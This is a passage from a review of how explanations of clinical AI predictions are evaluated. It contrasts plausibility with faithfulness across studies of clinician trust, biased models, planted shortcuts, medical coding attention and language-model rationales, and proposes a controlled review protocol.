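Attribution did best on every measure, though by small margins. Physicians' average rating of the importance of explanations rose from 1.50 before the five cases to 1.89 afterwards, while nurses' stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that physicians make more diagnostic decisions, where reasons are useful, while nurses more often follow set protocols. Nurses in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* similarly expected that nursing staff would probably not use a display of feature importance.

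Other clinicians have also preferred attribution scores. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German heart specialists about a system that warns of worsening heart failure. Most of them preferred SHAP because they found its graphics intuitive.

### Why liking an explanation does not measure its accuracy

GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, wrote the most popular explanations in Hou and Wang's survey. It received the admission note and the outcome to be explained, but had no access to the calculations of UmlsBERT, the model being explained. It could therefore have written the same rationale for any other model that made the same prediction.

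Hou and Wang also sorted participants' comments by theme. They counted an explanation as "accurate" if it matched clinicians' expectations and thought processes, which is a definition of plausibility. LIME did well on this theme, and 14 participants said its highlights matched their thinking. But in the removal tests in *A Practical Guide*, which used other models, LIME sometimes did worse than random highlights.

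Participants' dislike of the attention map doesn't show that it misreported the weights either. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT can give a large weight to a token that contributes almost nothing. A highlighted "of" may therefore accurately show a large weight that hardly mattered. The participants were right to find it unhelpful, but their reaction was not evidence of what UmlsBERT had used.

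Trust was also a poor measure in Brown and colleagues' study, because participants never saw a wrong prediction. The model classed all five patients as high risk, and a clinician on the team had checked beforehand that they looked high risk. The study therefore could not show whether explanations increased trust only when it was warranted. Participants also saw only the 13 measurements that appeared in at least one of the three explanations, so they could not tell whether all three had left out something important.

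*Fool Me Once?* (2024) proposes the better standard of whether an explanation helps a user tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients. Without an explanation, a clinician accepts 70 percent of the correct predictions and 70 percent of the wrong ones. A persuasive explanation raises both rates to 90 percent. An informative one raises acceptance of correct predictions to 90 percent but lowers acceptance of wrong ones to 30 percent.

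| | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | All predictions accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70 | 62 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90 | 74 |
| Informative explanation | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78 | 86 |

A good decision means accepting a correct prediction or rejecting a wrong one. The persuasive explanation produces the most trust, but the informative one produces the best decisions. The persuasive explanation still improves decisions overall, from 62 to 74, because the model is usually right. A trial can therefore find that explanations make clinicians more accurate even if the explanations do nothing to expose errors. The result of *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* could be interpreted this way, because its participants received only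 correct advice, a limitation noted in the paper.

Developers sometimes conflate trust with accuracy. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report increased their trust in a model that reads heartbeats, and the paper calls the survey's results "a strong validation of our XAI [explainable AI] approach". A note to its table more cautiously describes the survey as formative feedback. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* reports similarly favourable ratings from five clinicians but warns against taking them as evidence of clinical benefit.

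### How much explanations add to the prediction

To separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction, three studies had the same clinicians work without a model, then with its predictions, and then with predictions and explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested eight clinicians with a model that recommends insulin doses from hospital records.

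| Task | No model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Age of pregnancy, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Insulin dose, average error | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |

Average performance improved slightly further with explanations in all three studies, but none of these further gains was statistically significant. The studies were small, so they could have missed a modest benefit. The effect also varied between people, and some of the sonographers did worse with explanations than without.

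Explanations can change how much clinicians rely on advice even if accuracy hardly changes. A common measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

The weight a doctor gives a model's advice can be measured by how far the doctor's estimate moves toward the model's. If a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 40 percent, the model puts it at 80 percent and the doctor settles on 60 percent, the weight is 20 / 40 = 0.5. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, found that healthcare workers were more influenced by a system's forecasts of diagnoses when it explained them. Greater influence helps only when the advice is good. Cabitza (2023) uses the term "white-box paradox" for the danger that a clear, persuasive explanation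 will mislead the people it is meant to help.

### An insulin model with corrected and scrambled explanations

The study by He and colleagues is especially relevant because it used health records and varied the quality of the explanations. To explain a recommended dose, the team altered parts of the patient's record, ran the dosing model on the altered versions, and fitted a simpler formula to the results. The formula scores each factor, such as a blood glucose reading, and each pair of factors.

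Three specialists reviewed the explanations and objected to those that conflicted with medical knowledge. Engineers turned the objections into constraints on the scores. In outline, the procedure then looked for the scores $\alpha$ that minimise

$$L(\alpha) = \text{misfit}(\alpha) + \sum_k \lambda_k\,\text{Constraint}_k(\alpha)$$

The misfit measures how badly the scores reproduce the dosing model's outputs for the altered records. Each constraint penalises scores that the specialists would consider unreasonable, and $\lambda_k$ sets the size of the penalty.

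After this correction, the ten highest-ranked factors included 80.6 percent of those that experts had picked as most influential, up from 58.6 percent. But the dosing model had not changed. Scores chosen only to minimise the misfit would reproduce its outputs at least as well as the corrected ones, so the constraints made the explanations more plausible but possibly less faithful. One constraint limited how much the explanations emphasised missing entries. If the dosing model relied heavily on missing entries, the corrected explanation would understate this, and a reviewer would not have the chance to object.

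Clinicians' confidence in their doses, on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged 7.18 without the model, 7.79 with its recommendation, and 8.49 with both the recommendation and the corrected explanation. The error in their doses also fell, mainly among junior clinicians. The clinicians had seen the same cases in the earlier phases, at least a week apart, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

For ten cases, He and colleagues kept the dosing model's recommendations but secretly scrambled the explanations by pairing factors with the wrong contributions. The benefit of the explanations then shrank or turned into harm, especially for junior clinicians. This shows that the benefit depended on the explanations' content. But the study's measure of benefit combined accuracy and confidence, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from worse doses and how much from lower confidence.

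That test paired an implausible explanation with a normal recommendation. He and colleagues did not test the opposite case, a plausible explanation for a bad recommendation, which is what a shortcut that passes expert review creates. Their results give some reason to worry about this case, because clinicians who trust good advice less when the explanation looks wrong may also trust bad advice more when the explanation looks right.

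### When the model is deliberately wrong

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the best-known trial with a faulty model, published by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

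Each participant began with two cases without a model. Six more cases came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. A random half of the participants also saw explanations based on the X-ray images. Accuracy without a model was 73.0 percent, and the table shows how it changed.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
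|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions did considerable harm, and explanations reduced it by only about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial does not rule out a useful benefit. Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research* reports the team's conclusion that the explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models".

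The 9.1-point fall in the trial is the difference between no advice and biased advice with an explanation. The same biased advice caused a slightly larger fall without an explanation, so the trial shows that explanations failed to protect clinicians, not that they caused the harm. Later papers sometimes use the trial to support a stronger claim. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), for example, cites the 9.1-point fall while arguing that explanations can make people worse at detecting errors.

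Clinicians can be very good at rejecting bad advice when the error is obvious. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse and a screen showing drug doses that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written the recommendations, and some were dangerously high or low. The doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. Including cases where they asked for a senior opinion, they caught 92 percent of the unsafe ones.

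The explanations seem to have contributed little to this. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed where 19 of these doctors looked in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. Their gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, but nearly all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. The average for each explanation was 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample. The doctors rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 out of 4 overall, but their ratings of the four types were unrelated to how much they looked at them.

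An intensive-care doctor can recognise a dangerous dose without an explanation. A predicted heart-failure risk of 0.30 is much harder to check, because 0.10 or 0.50 might look equally reasonable for the same patient. Clinicians who use risk models therefore need a good explanation more than the doctors in the simulation did, and are less able to notice when an explanation makes a bad prediction look reasonable.

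### Detecting a shortcut that nobody has mentioned

Jabbour and colleagues measured diagnoses, so participants did not have to decide whether the model was sound. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested that judgment more directly by planting shortcuts in image models. In one dataset, they pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They then added the tag to other X-rays and checked whether the model now classed them as pre-puberty. They counted a model as relying on a shortcut if this happened more than 85 percent of the time.

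Heat maps from several attribution methods highlighted the tag when it was in the image. A reviewer who saw only X-rays without the tag would get no direct sign of the problem, because there was nothing to highlight. The maps also gave false alarms, partly highlighting the tag even for a model that ignored it. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the methods revealed it reliably.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. Some saw only its predictions. Others also saw a heat-map, a ranking of influential training images, or the output of TCAV, a method that scores how much user-chosen concepts affect the prediction. The team warned half of the participants about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

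| | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat-map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked without a warning, since participants gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale, and so did not clearly reject it. This is a fair reading, but people who saw heat-maps or TCAV without a warning still rated the shortcut model one point below the sound one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two equally. The explanations helped participants distinguish the models, though not enough to keep a faulty one out of use. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model.

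*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the result with a different way of scoring explanations, and argues that some explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts. Such a score can show that explanations contain information about a shortcut, but finding out whether a clinician would notice that information requires an experiment with people.

Another experiment tested whether explanations help people compare working models of different quality. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, recruited 180 students with no background in the field. In one test, participants rated the reliability of three image networks, one of which was known to be more reliable than the other two. They saw only photographs that all three had classified correctly, so they could not use the predictions to tell the networks apart. Heat-maps helped no more than having no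 explanation, while counterfactual explanations helped most. The title is broader than the evidence supports, because the study used "attention" to mean heat-maps from methods such as LIME and did not test a transformer's attention weights.

### How far image results apply to codes and visits

Most of this evidence comes from images, so its percentages should not be applied to health records. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to data recorded over time. They cite work on text in which the success of attribution methods depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset.

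Highlighted health records should be easier to review than highlighted images in one respect. A heat map on an X-ray may cover part of the heart and part of a lung, so the viewer has to guess which one mattered, whereas a highlighted code in a record has a defined meaning.

The shortcuts, however, are probably harder to recognise, since most have medical names. If a model responds to the decision to order a lactate test, the map doesn't show the problem, so the case is more like the model that relied on a blurred background than the one that relied on a hospital's tag. The 2022 experiment suggests that reviewers would be especially likely to miss such a shortcut if nobody told them to look for it.

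No published trial seems to have given clinicians attention maps from a health-record model with a planted shortcut. The closest record-based evidence is He and colleagues' test with scrambled explanations. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) reports a much smaller exercise, in which one endocrinologist judged patients' risk from clinical notes before and after reading a model's explanations. The specialist's judgement never changed, although some explanations sounded plausible while stressing weak or irrelevant signals. The paper takes this as a sign that the explanations were not unduly persuasive, but one senior specialist's response to a handful of cases is weak evidence of how a junior doctor would react.

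### The case for explanations as a prompt for questions

Supporters of explanations can accept most of these findings and still argue that the experiments' standard is too high. An explanation can be useful if it gives an expert something specific to question or draws attention to a reading they had overlooked, even if a clinician working alone could not diagnose a faulty model from a picture.

There is good evidence that clinicians weigh explanations against their own judgement. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while considering an AI system's treatment recommendations. Some ignored the advice throughout and others relied on it in every decision, but many negotiated, accepting parts of a recommendation and weighing the rest against their own judgement. In Brown and colleagues' study, participants changed the ranking of about 0.7 measurements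 on average after each explanation, so explanations sometimes made them reconsider what mattered. Digital Health Insights reports that in a study of skin conditions, trained clinicians resisted written explanations that conflicted with their own judgement and used them to check their reasoning.

Some of the strongest evidence that clinicians perform better when shown explanations comes from a study of radiologists that Haas and colleagues describe. Radiologists who saw heat-maps made more accurate diagnoses than those who saw only the model's output, but they also overruled the model less often when it was wrong. The persuasive explanation in the example of 100 patients produced the same pattern.

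Similarly, clinicians' resistance to explanations that conflict with their judgement protects them from explanations that look wrong, but not from shortcuts with sensible medical names. The TCAV result suggests a remedy, since participants rejected the faulty model when they knew that shortcuts were possible and had a tool for testing specific concepts. A hospital could therefore give reviewers a list of suspected shortcuts, such as test orders and late-entered codes, before they look at any highlights.

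## Combining expert review with tests of the model

Even reviewers who know which shortcuts to look for can't tell from an attention map whether the model used the codes it highlights. That requires testing the model, which a few studies have done alongside expert review. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also recommends combining review with testing for written explanations, because a model's answer can be complete and correct even if its stated reasons did not produce it.

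### Medical coding from discharge summaries

Medical coding models predict the diagnosis and procedure codes for a hospital stay from the patient's discharge summary, and their attention maps highlight words in that summary. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) introduced CAML, a model that computes separate attention weights for each of nearly 9,000 codes, so its map for heart failure can differ from its map for pneumonia.

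A physician reviewed four snippets of text for each of 100 randomly drawn predicted codes, without being told which method had chosen each snippet. Each snippet was the four-word phrase that a method ranked highest, plus five words on either side. The physician marked every snippet that adequately explained the code, and could mark some as highly informative.

| Source of the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
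|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The method in the second row picks the phrase whose wording is closest to the code's official description. It uses no trained model, so it can't explain a prediction, yet the physician approved its snippets about as often as CAML's. The comparison favoured it somewhat, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out cases in which no phrase matched the description (about 12 percent of cases in the test set). They included it as a rival method, but it works better as a control, because it shows how often a physician will approve snippets that have no connection to the model.

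Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, tested the attention of CAML and two later models, LAAT and PLM-ICD, for both faithfulness and plausibility. To test faithfulness, they reran the models with the most-attended tokens either removed or kept as the only input. PLM-ICD, a transformer, did well with only its 200 most-attended tokens, which were 11 to 16 percent of the text. Its precision fell by 10 percent on the 50 most common codes and by 25 percent on the full set. But removing the most-attended tokens hurt PLM-ICD's performance less than LAAT's. The researchers suggest that PLM-ICD recovers the information from the remaining text.

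To test plausibility, medical professionals marked the text that supported each code in 150 summaries. On an overlap score from 0 to 100, the three models' attention scored between 3 and 5, while Gemini 2 Flash, a general-purpose language model asked to find the supporting text, scored 30. Part of this gap comes from the effect of selection length on the score. Each code had about 13 marked tokens on average, so if the comparison was code by code, a selection of 200 tokens that included all 13 would still score only about 12. Like GPT-4 in Hou and Wang's survey, Gemini had no access to the calculations of the models being explained.

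Plausibility scores depend heavily on the scoring rule. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) reports that the best coding model it tested found at least one correct token in roughly 80 percent of cases. Two of its authors read the evidence that had not matched and judged that about half of it meant the same as the human evidence. The models and data differ between the two studies, but a developer who wanted a high plausibility score could get one by counting a single shared token as success.

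### A classifier in place of the clinician

In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) set out to measure the faithfulness and plausibility of explanations for DR-CAML, a variant of CAML. They explained it with a proxy, a set of simple linear formulas trained to reproduce DR-CAML's probabilities from the words in the summary. They tested faithfulness by comparing the proxy's outputs with DR-CAML's on new summaries. The correlation with DR-CAML's outputs was 0.79 for the proxy and −0.20 for a logistic regression trained on the true codes.

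Similar outputs are weak evidence of faithfulness, since two models can produce the same output from different words. A more direct test would have been to delete the proxy's top phrase from a summary and run DR-CAML again.

A bigger problem with the plausibility test was that the record of which method produced which snippet was lost, although Mullenbach and colleagues had shared the physician's ratings. Wood-Doughty and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict those ratings from only the wording of the snippet and the code's description. It was correct on 67.2 percent of held-out snippets, and on 60.6 percent when they held out all the snippets for a code together. The physician had approved about 42 percent of snippets, so a classifier that always answered "no" would have been correct about 58 percent of the time.

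This classifier classified 65 of the proxy's 99 snippets as plausible, and 48 of DR-CAML's. When the researchers allowed for its uncertainty, the ranges overlapped heavily, at 39 to 59 for the proxy and 34 to 52 for DR-CAML. On the snippets the physician had seen, it also ranked logistic regression and the convolutional network above CAML, the reverse of the physician's ranking. The classifier is too poor a substitute for a clinician to settle which explanations are more plausible.

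### A transformer's links compared with doctors' links

Leygonie, Lobry and Wendling (2025), in *Evaluating Transformers Learning by Representing Self-Attention Weights as a Graph*, compared attention with medical knowledge that doctors had written down themselves. They used a BEHRT model trained on French hospital data to predict the diagnoses at a patient's next visit. From its correct predictions, they took the last-layer attention between each pair of diagnoses and used the median across patients as the strength of the link. They kept the diagnoses with the largest gradients and those linked to them. Two doctors then each drew the links they considered real, for reasons that could include cause, shared treatment or how often the codes occur. The score is

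$$E = w_{in} - w_{out}$$

where $w_{in}$ is the share of attention weight on links that the doctor also drew and $w_{out}$ is the share on all other links. It ranges from −1 to 1.

For predictions of childbirth, the score reached 1 once the researchers dropped links weaker than 0.13 or 0.15, depending on the doctor. For high blood pressure, the score fell as they dropped weaker links, so the doctors had often not drawn the model's strongest links. Yet the model correctly predicted high blood pressure for 514 of 2,000 patients and childbirth for only 190 of 2,000. Leygonie and colleagues attribute this to the many different histories that can lead to high blood pressure.

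Asking doctors to draw links themselves is a stricter test than asking them to approve a finished map, but the score needs a baseline. If a doctor linked 60 percent of the pairs, attention spread at random would score 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The childbirth score stayed at or below 0.25 until the researchers dropped the weaker links, and the perfect score after that may depend on only a few links. The study also used only correct predictions, where faulty links are least likely to show up. It didn't test whether removing a linked diagnosis changed the prediction, so $E$ measures only how plausible the links are.

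In *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing what their model used. They explained predictions of worsening asthma with Integrated Gradients and checked the top factors against the medical literature. They also ran a version of the model whose input included which laboratory tests a patient had received but not the results. It scored 0.676 for predicting loss of asthma control, compared with 0.682 when the results were included, on a measure where guessing would score 0.5. The results added little to this prediction, although the researchers offer physiological reasons for many of them.

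A reader can easily justify a finding with an explanation that only partly fits. Du and colleagues report that higher blood urea nitrogen and a higher kidney filtration rate both went with a lower risk, and suggest that healthy kidneys reflect better general health. But urea nitrogen usually rises when the kidneys work poorly, so this explanation fits only the filtration rate. They do warn that such associations may reflect where and why doctors ordered the tests.

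### Evidence cited by a language model

*Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two questions more carefully. Its system, Cedar, uses a general-purpose language model to predict outcomes for children with diabetes. Cedar produces a written rationale and a table of the record values it relied on, ranked by importance, instead of an attention map. The researchers tested faithfulness by hiding those values and asked experts to judge the rationales.

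Hiding the ten values that Cedar ranked highest moved its predicted probability by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.065 for ten values chosen at random. The ranking therefore reflected what affected the prediction. Hiding a single cited value had much less effect, moving the probability by at least 0.10 only 8 percent of the time in type 2 diabetes and 5 percent in type 1.

For the review, two specialists in childhood diabetes read 63 rationales without seeing the predicted probability or the true outcome, and named the prediction that each rationale supported. The sample deliberately included correct and incorrect predictions of both kinds. One specialist named Cedar's prediction in 92.1 percent of cases and the other in 88.9 percent, and they agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.81. High figures are to be expected, since the rationales were written to support Cedar's predictions.

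The incorrect predictions were more informative. Cedar was wrong in 31 of the cases, and at least one specialist made the same wrong call in 29 of them. Palacios and colleagues conclude that readers cannot detect Cedar's errors from its rationales. They could not have found this by sampling only correct predictions.

Another of their analyses suggests why. Cedar mostly predicted that a child's last recorded state would continue, so many of its errors were missed changes that nothing in the record indicated. A specialist reading the same history would tend to make the same prediction. An explanation can therefore be plausible and faithful even when the prediction is wrong.

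Both specialists co-authored the study, which is a weakness. The researchers also chose cases for the review and the masking test in different ways, so the results don't show whether the rationales that convinced the specialists were the faithful ones.

### Control regions on chest X-rays

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) audited models that answer questions about chest X-rays. They used 637 images in which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings, and measured how much of a model's attention fell inside the correct box. As a control, they repeated the measurement with boxes in the wrong place. Such controls would transfer well to health records.

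| Box | Share of attention inside, for MedGemma |
|---|---|
| Correct | 3.7% |
| Shifted | 4.2% |
| Random, of random size | 4.8% |
| Random, far away | 5.2% |

The 3.7 percent figure means little by itself because the boxes are small. The controls show that attention was no more concentrated on the finding than on other parts of the image. On a second set of images, with exact outlines, attention fell on the findings more than expected by chance, but no method put more than 22 percent of its weight inside them.

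The researchers then covered each of 256 squares of an image in turn and recorded how the answer changed. In the first set of images, MedGemma's attention correlated slightly negatively with these effects (−0.098), so covering the squares with more attention tended to change the answer slightly less.

They also checked that a good map could pass. Two classifiers trained on chest X-rays scored far better than chance on the outlines, although their maps came from an explanation method other than attention. It is also worth checking that a model uses its input at all. In another model, LLaVA-RAD, attention correlated positively with the effect of covering squares of the image (0.137), but 99.1 percent of the model's answers were the same without the image.

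### What random highlights would score

In a health record, the equivalent of a misplaced box is a random set of codes. Suppose a patient's record has 40 codes and a clinician would consider 24 of them related to the outcome. Five codes drawn at random contain

$$5 \times \frac{24}{40} = 3$$

plausible ones on average, or 60 percent. If reviewers approve four of the model's five highlights, the 80 percent has to be compared with 60 percent, not with zero. The same correction as in kappa gives (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5, so the highlights are halfway between chance and perfect.

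One patient isn't enough to show even this, because a random set of five codes would contain at least four plausible ones about 32 percent of the time. Across 30 such patients, the average for random sets would usually be within about 8 percentage points of 60 percent, so an average of 80 percent would be clear evidence that the highlighted codes were more plausible than randomly chosen ones.

Random codes are an easy control to beat. If the five most common codes in each record, such as high blood pressure, scored 76 percent, the map would be only 4 points better than a list anyone could make without a model. CAML's attention failed a similar comparison, scoring 46 against 48 for a method that matched words.

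### A review that could fail

None of these studies combines all the precautions, but a developer could do so in the following steps.

1. Draw cases at random from four groups: correct warnings, false alarms, correct reassurances and missed cases. Report the groups separately, because their proportions in the sample won't match those in the hospital.
2. Recruit reviewers from outside the team. Hide the prediction, the outcome and the source of each highlight, much as the organisers of the gestational diabetes panel did.
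3. For every patient, prepare control lists of the same length as the model's: random codes from the record, its commonest codes, and the top codes from an untrained copy of the model. The untrained copy shows which highlights come from the model's design and random starting values.
4. Merge the lists, add a few codes from other patients' records and shuffle them. Reviewers judge each code once, and the developer works out each list's approval rate afterwards.
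5. Ask reviewers whether each code should raise or lower the risk, as well as whether it is relevant.
6. Train another copy of the model with a planted shortcut, and see whether reviewers object to it.
7. Report kappa along with the approval rates.
8. Run deletion tests on the same cases, with random deletions for comparison.

Far fewer explanations pass review when reviewers must also judge the direction of a factor's effect. In the insulin study, He and colleagues asked specialists to judge the factor, its direction and the size of its effect. Before the team corrected the explanations, the specialists accepted 89.8 percent of items on the factor alone, 63.3 percent when the direction also had to be right, and 52.5 percent when the size did too. The deletion test can show direction, which an attention map does not. Comparing that direction with the reviewers' answers would reveal a model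 that treats asthma as protective.

The planted shortcut should be a medically plausible code, or reviewers will spot it too easily. A developer could add an order for a lactate test to the training records of 90 percent of patients who had the outcome and 10 percent of those who did not. To confirm that the model had learned the shortcut, the developer could check that adding the order to new records raises the predicted risk. Reviewers won't detect the shortcut by judging codes one at a time, because a lactate order is reasonable for any one patient. They should instead see perhaps 20 maps from the ordinary model and 20 from the altered one, without being told which model is which, and say whether they would object to either.

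If reviewers object to both equally often, their approval is no evidence of whether a model uses shortcuts of this kind. Repeating the exercise with several shortcuts would show how often a faulty model passes review, a figure missing from estimates of how much a favourable review should count.

The developer should decide in advance what would count as failure, because it is too easy to find a reason to accept a disappointing result afterward. For example, the map might fail if its approval rate is less than 10 percentage points above that of the most common codes, or if deleting the codes it highlights changes the prediction no more than deleting random codes does.

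### Plausible or not, faithful or not

*Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging, advises developers to assess plausibility and faithfulness independently. Both are matters of degree, so the table below depends on the cut-offs the developer chose beforehand.

| | Faithful: deletion tests show that the model used the highlights | Not shown to be faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible: approval clearly beats the controls** | The developer can say that the model relied on clinically relevant codes in these cases. Direction, timing and accuracy still need checking. | The developer can say that the highlights are relevant to the illness, but should not present them as reasons for the prediction. |
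| **Not plausible** | The developer can say that the model relied on something unexpected, and should find out whether it is a fault or a real pattern. | The developer can't draw a conclusion about the model from the map, and should try another explanation method. |

The top-left cell is the best result, but it includes models that use asthma in the wrong direction and wrong predictions that convinced the specialists, like Cedar's. The snippets chosen for their similarity to a code's description belong in the top-right cell because they read well but have no connection to the model.

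*Evaluating Explainability* illustrates the bottom left with a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using the patient information printed in the background of a scan. An explanation that highlights this text looks wrong to a clinician but describes the model correctly. A developer who kept only plausible explanations would discard the one that revealed the fault.

Before placing a map in the right-hand column, the developer should also delete related codes together, as with furosemide and breathlessness.
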